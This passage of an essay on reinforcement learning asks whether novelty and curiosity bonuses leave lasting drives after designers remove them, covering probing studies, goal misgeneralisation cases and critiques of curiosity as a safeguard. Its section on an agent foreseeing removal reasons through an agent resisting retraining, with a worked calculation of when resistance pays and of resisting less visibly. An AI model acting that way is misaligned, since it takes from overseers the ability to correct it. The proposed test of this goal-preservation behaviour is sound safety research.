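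In another game, the agent sees an object at the start and must choose the matching one at a distant junction. Two networks trained without a bonus never learned the task, although probes could identify the object from their memories with scores of 0.93 and 0.88. Networks with random, untrained weights scored between 0.94 and 1.00. The probe scores are therefore weak evidence that the trained networks had the information and failed to use it, and the test could not detect any improvement from the bonus.

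These results are evidence against the idea that a bonus works mainly by improving what the agent stores in memory. The bonus may still leave something in the policy, because a habit of exploring can change how an agent uses the same memory. The study compared agents with and without a bonus but did not remove the bonus from a trained agent. The probing covered only two runs per setting, and a linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

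Malegaonkar and colleagues also found that when each wrong step on MysteryPath carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for success, agents without a bonus stopped leaving tiles they had learned were safe, and none learned to reach the goal. A bonus restored exploration, even when it averaged only 0.3 times the penalty per step. A small penalty might therefore end exploration soon after a designer removes the bonus. But the agents that stopped exploring had never found the goal, so the result may not hold for an agent that has already learned that exploring can lead to a reward.

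### How novelty could become a goal

A habit of opening cupboards is different from a goal of seeing new things. If the designer locks the cupboards, a robot with only the habit might pull at the doors or move on, while one with the goal would look for a key or search elsewhere. One way such a goal could arise is through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training.

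Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2022, using the game CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use. This closely resembles option-hoarding, although the designers had rewarded only opening chests.

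Rohin Shah and colleagues described a similar case later that year. Their agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. It had trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

None of these experiments rewarded novelty, so they support the concern only by analogy. A novelty bonus makes the concern stronger in one respect, because it rewards new experience itself, whereas the keys and shields were useful only for earning reward. An agent that learned to seek new things would have learned its training reward correctly. Its goal would become a mistake only when the designer removed the bonus and wanted the agent to pursue only the task.

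The agent must also be able to tell what is new. The training program stores the visit counts, and the policy usually does not receive them. A policy that receives only the current screen has no record of whether it has been in a room before, so it can learn which rooms used to earn a bonus but not a general rule to seek unfamiliar ones. In MysteryPath, the episodic bonus lowered the success rate of a network without memory from 6 per cent to almost zero. A network with memory can keep track of where it has been in the current episode. An episodic bonus and a policy with memory therefore seem more likely to produce a general goal of seeking novelty than lifetime counts and a policy without memory.

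### Whether a capable agent still needs the drive

Steven Byrnes thinks designers could probably remove curiosity at some point. He expects a future system that learns from scratch to need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing about the world and can't tell what might be useful. Once it knows more, it can investigate for other reasons. For example, a system trying to invent a better solar cell would look for surprising results because it had learned that they often lead to better cells.

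Byrnes compares this to reading a very boring book, despite curiosity pushing him away from it, because it will help with something he wants to do. One critic objected that situations change, and that a system without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose or a hot floor during a rescue. Byrnes replied that a chess program doesn't need a built-in desire to protect its queen, because it can learn from experience when losing the queen is bad. A sufficiently capable system could likewise learn when it needs more information.

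In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares distinguishes three things people call "curiosity": something they enjoy for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and the behaviour that helps them understand the world. An AI system probably needs the behaviour to achieve difficult things, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value curiosity in itself. Soares compares this to survival. A machine that has to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death, because being hit would stop it from fetching the coffee.

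One reader objected in the comments that this leaves out how a system becomes so capable. Curiosity drives are an effective addition to the reward during training, so designers are likely to use them unless they deliberately avoid them. Byrnes would largely agree about early training. Another commenter expected curious behaviour to appear only where it increases reward. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas every new robot cat could start with the weights of a trained one. The new robots would need to explore less, but they would also inherit any exploratory habits in those weights.

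These arguments give good reason to think that a capable system could work without a permanent bonus, but they do not show that an appetite for novelty would disappear once the bonus was removed. Byrnes's claim is mainly about whether the system would still be capable, and Soares's is about what can be inferred from useful behaviour. Both claims could be true even if the earlier training had a lasting effect.

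It is harder to detect whether the drive persists when information helps with the agent's task, because an agent that had lost the drive completely might still investigate a great deal. To tell the difference, a researcher has to watch the agent where new information has no use.

### If the agent sees the removal coming

An agent that understood its situation could have a reason to resist losing a goal. If it values new experiences and expects retraining to make it seek fewer of them, then by its present values retraining is a loss. This goal-preservation argument needs several premises:

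- The agent values novelty itself and does not merely have habits that once led to it.
- It cares about what happens after the change, including after the current episode.
- It knows that the change is coming and correctly predicts what the change will do.
- It has some way to prevent or delay the change.
- The expected gain from resisting outweighs the cost, including harm to anything else the agent values.

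Suppose an agent expects 100 units of novelty if the designer leaves it alone and 10 if she retrains it. Resisting would lose it 20 units and succeed 30 per cent of the time. The expected gain is 0.3 × 90, or 27, which is more than the 20 it would lose, so the agent resists. If it has already explored most of its surroundings, it might expect only 30 units without retraining. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 20, or 6, so the agent does not resist. An agent that values having options could keep the stronger incentive indefinitely, because empowerment does not fade as the surroundings become familiar.

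What the agent would protect depends on what it values. An agent that values receiving the bonus has a reason to protect the code that computes it. An agent that values new experiences could accept the deletion of that code, since its values are in its weights, but it would have a reason to avoid retraining. An agent that explores only out of habit would have no reason to protect the code or avoid retraining. An agent that expected to lose its interest in novelty might also resist less visibly, by exploring as much as possible beforehand.

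The premises that the agent values novelty and cares about what happens after the current episode are the most doubtful for present-day exploration agents. Most of the game-playing agents described earlier have no information about their designer's plans and no action that affects those plans. Ring and Orseau's idealised knowledge-seeking agent became more cautious when its environment could change its code, as expected from the argument. But its goal was part of its definition, so its behaviour is not evidence about whether training on a bonus would produce such a goal.

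### Keeping curiosity as a safeguard

Elon Musk has proposed keeping curiosity permanently. When he launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that the safest system would be one as curious as possible about the universe. He reasoned that such a system would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

Soares answers this kind of argument in a footnote, without naming Musk. He writes that even if a system were curious about people, keeping them around would not be the most effective way to satisfy its curiosity. Byrnes worries that curiosity could compete with concern for people in a system that has both. He does not want a robot that finds him in a burning house to be torn between saving him and finding out how people behave when they are on fire. Parisi and colleagues raise the same concern about existing technology, warning that a self-driving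 car must not run over pedestrians out of curiosity.

The bonuses offer little support for the proposal. A count-based bonus shrinks as people become familiar, and a prediction-error bonus can be larger for television static than for a conversation. Byrnes adds that undirected curiosity might lead a system to spend all its time finding patterns in clouds or in a simple computer program. A reward for learning progress would support the proposal better, because people keep creating things worth learning about. But a system could also learn a great deal from people by deceiving them, confining them or experimenting on them. To protect people, it would need a separate concern for their welfare, which would make curiosity much less necessary as a safeguard.

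Designers who kept the drive on purpose would be trying to make the system value discovery for its own sake. That would also supply the hardest premise to establish in the goal-preservation argument, that the system values something for its own sake. If they later changed their minds, they might have to remove a goal that the system had a reason to keep.

### A direct test

The transfer, erosion and probing experiments each address only part of the question. A direct test would be to train agents with a bonus, remove it, and compare their exploration with that of other agents that do the task equally well.

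A suitable environment would be a building where the agent has to deliver an object, with side rooms irrelevant to the delivery. The episode should continue for a few hundred steps after the delivery, so a quick agent still has time to wander. In one version, entering a side room would carry no penalty. In another, each step there would lower the task reward by 0.001, to test whether a small penalty is enough to end the habit.

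The researcher would need at least four groups, each with ten or more runs:

- **Bonus removed:** These agents train on the task reward and a novelty bonus until they deliver the object 95 per cent of the time, and then the bonus stops.
- **No bonus:** These agents reach the same success rate and delivery time with the help of demonstrations or easier starting positions.
- **Unrelated bonus:** These agents receive an extra reward of similar size that has nothing to do with novelty, to check whether losing any reward changes behaviour.
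- **New network:** These agents learn the task from the recorded experience of the first group but inherit none of its weights.

The last group matters because agents with a bonus also see more of the building. If the new networks explore as much as the agents that lost their bonus, the recorded experience may be enough to explain the behaviour. If they explore less, the difference probably comes from the old weights.

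When the bonus is removed, the researcher would save a frozen copy of every agent and continue training the originals on the task alone. She would test the copies and the originals at regular intervals, in familiar buildings and in new ones, and measure the share of free time each agent spends in side rooms it has not yet visited in that episode. Suppose the agents that lost their bonus start at 30 per cent and fall to 15 after 100,000 updates, while the agents that never had one stay at 5. The gap between the two groups has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 10. If it continues to shrink at the same proportional rate, it will halve about every 76,000 updates.

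A researcher could separate habits from goals by blocking the usual doors and opening a longer route to the same unvisited rooms. An agent with a fixed habit should keep returning to the doors, while one that seeks novelty should learn or plan a way around them. The researcher could then offer a choice between a new room and a small task reward, and raise the reward until the agent takes it. The reward at that point would show how much the agent will give up for novelty.

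The same design works for empowerment if the side rooms contain keys that are useless for the delivery and the researcher counts how many the agent keeps. Testing foresight requires an agent that can understand a message about its own training. The researcher would tell some agents that retraining will reduce their exploration, and others that it will change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls. Both groups would have a harmless switch that delays the retraining. If agents trained with a bonus used the switch more often than equally skilled agents trained without a bonus, and only when told that retraining would reduce their exploration, that would be evidence that they were trying to keep a goal.
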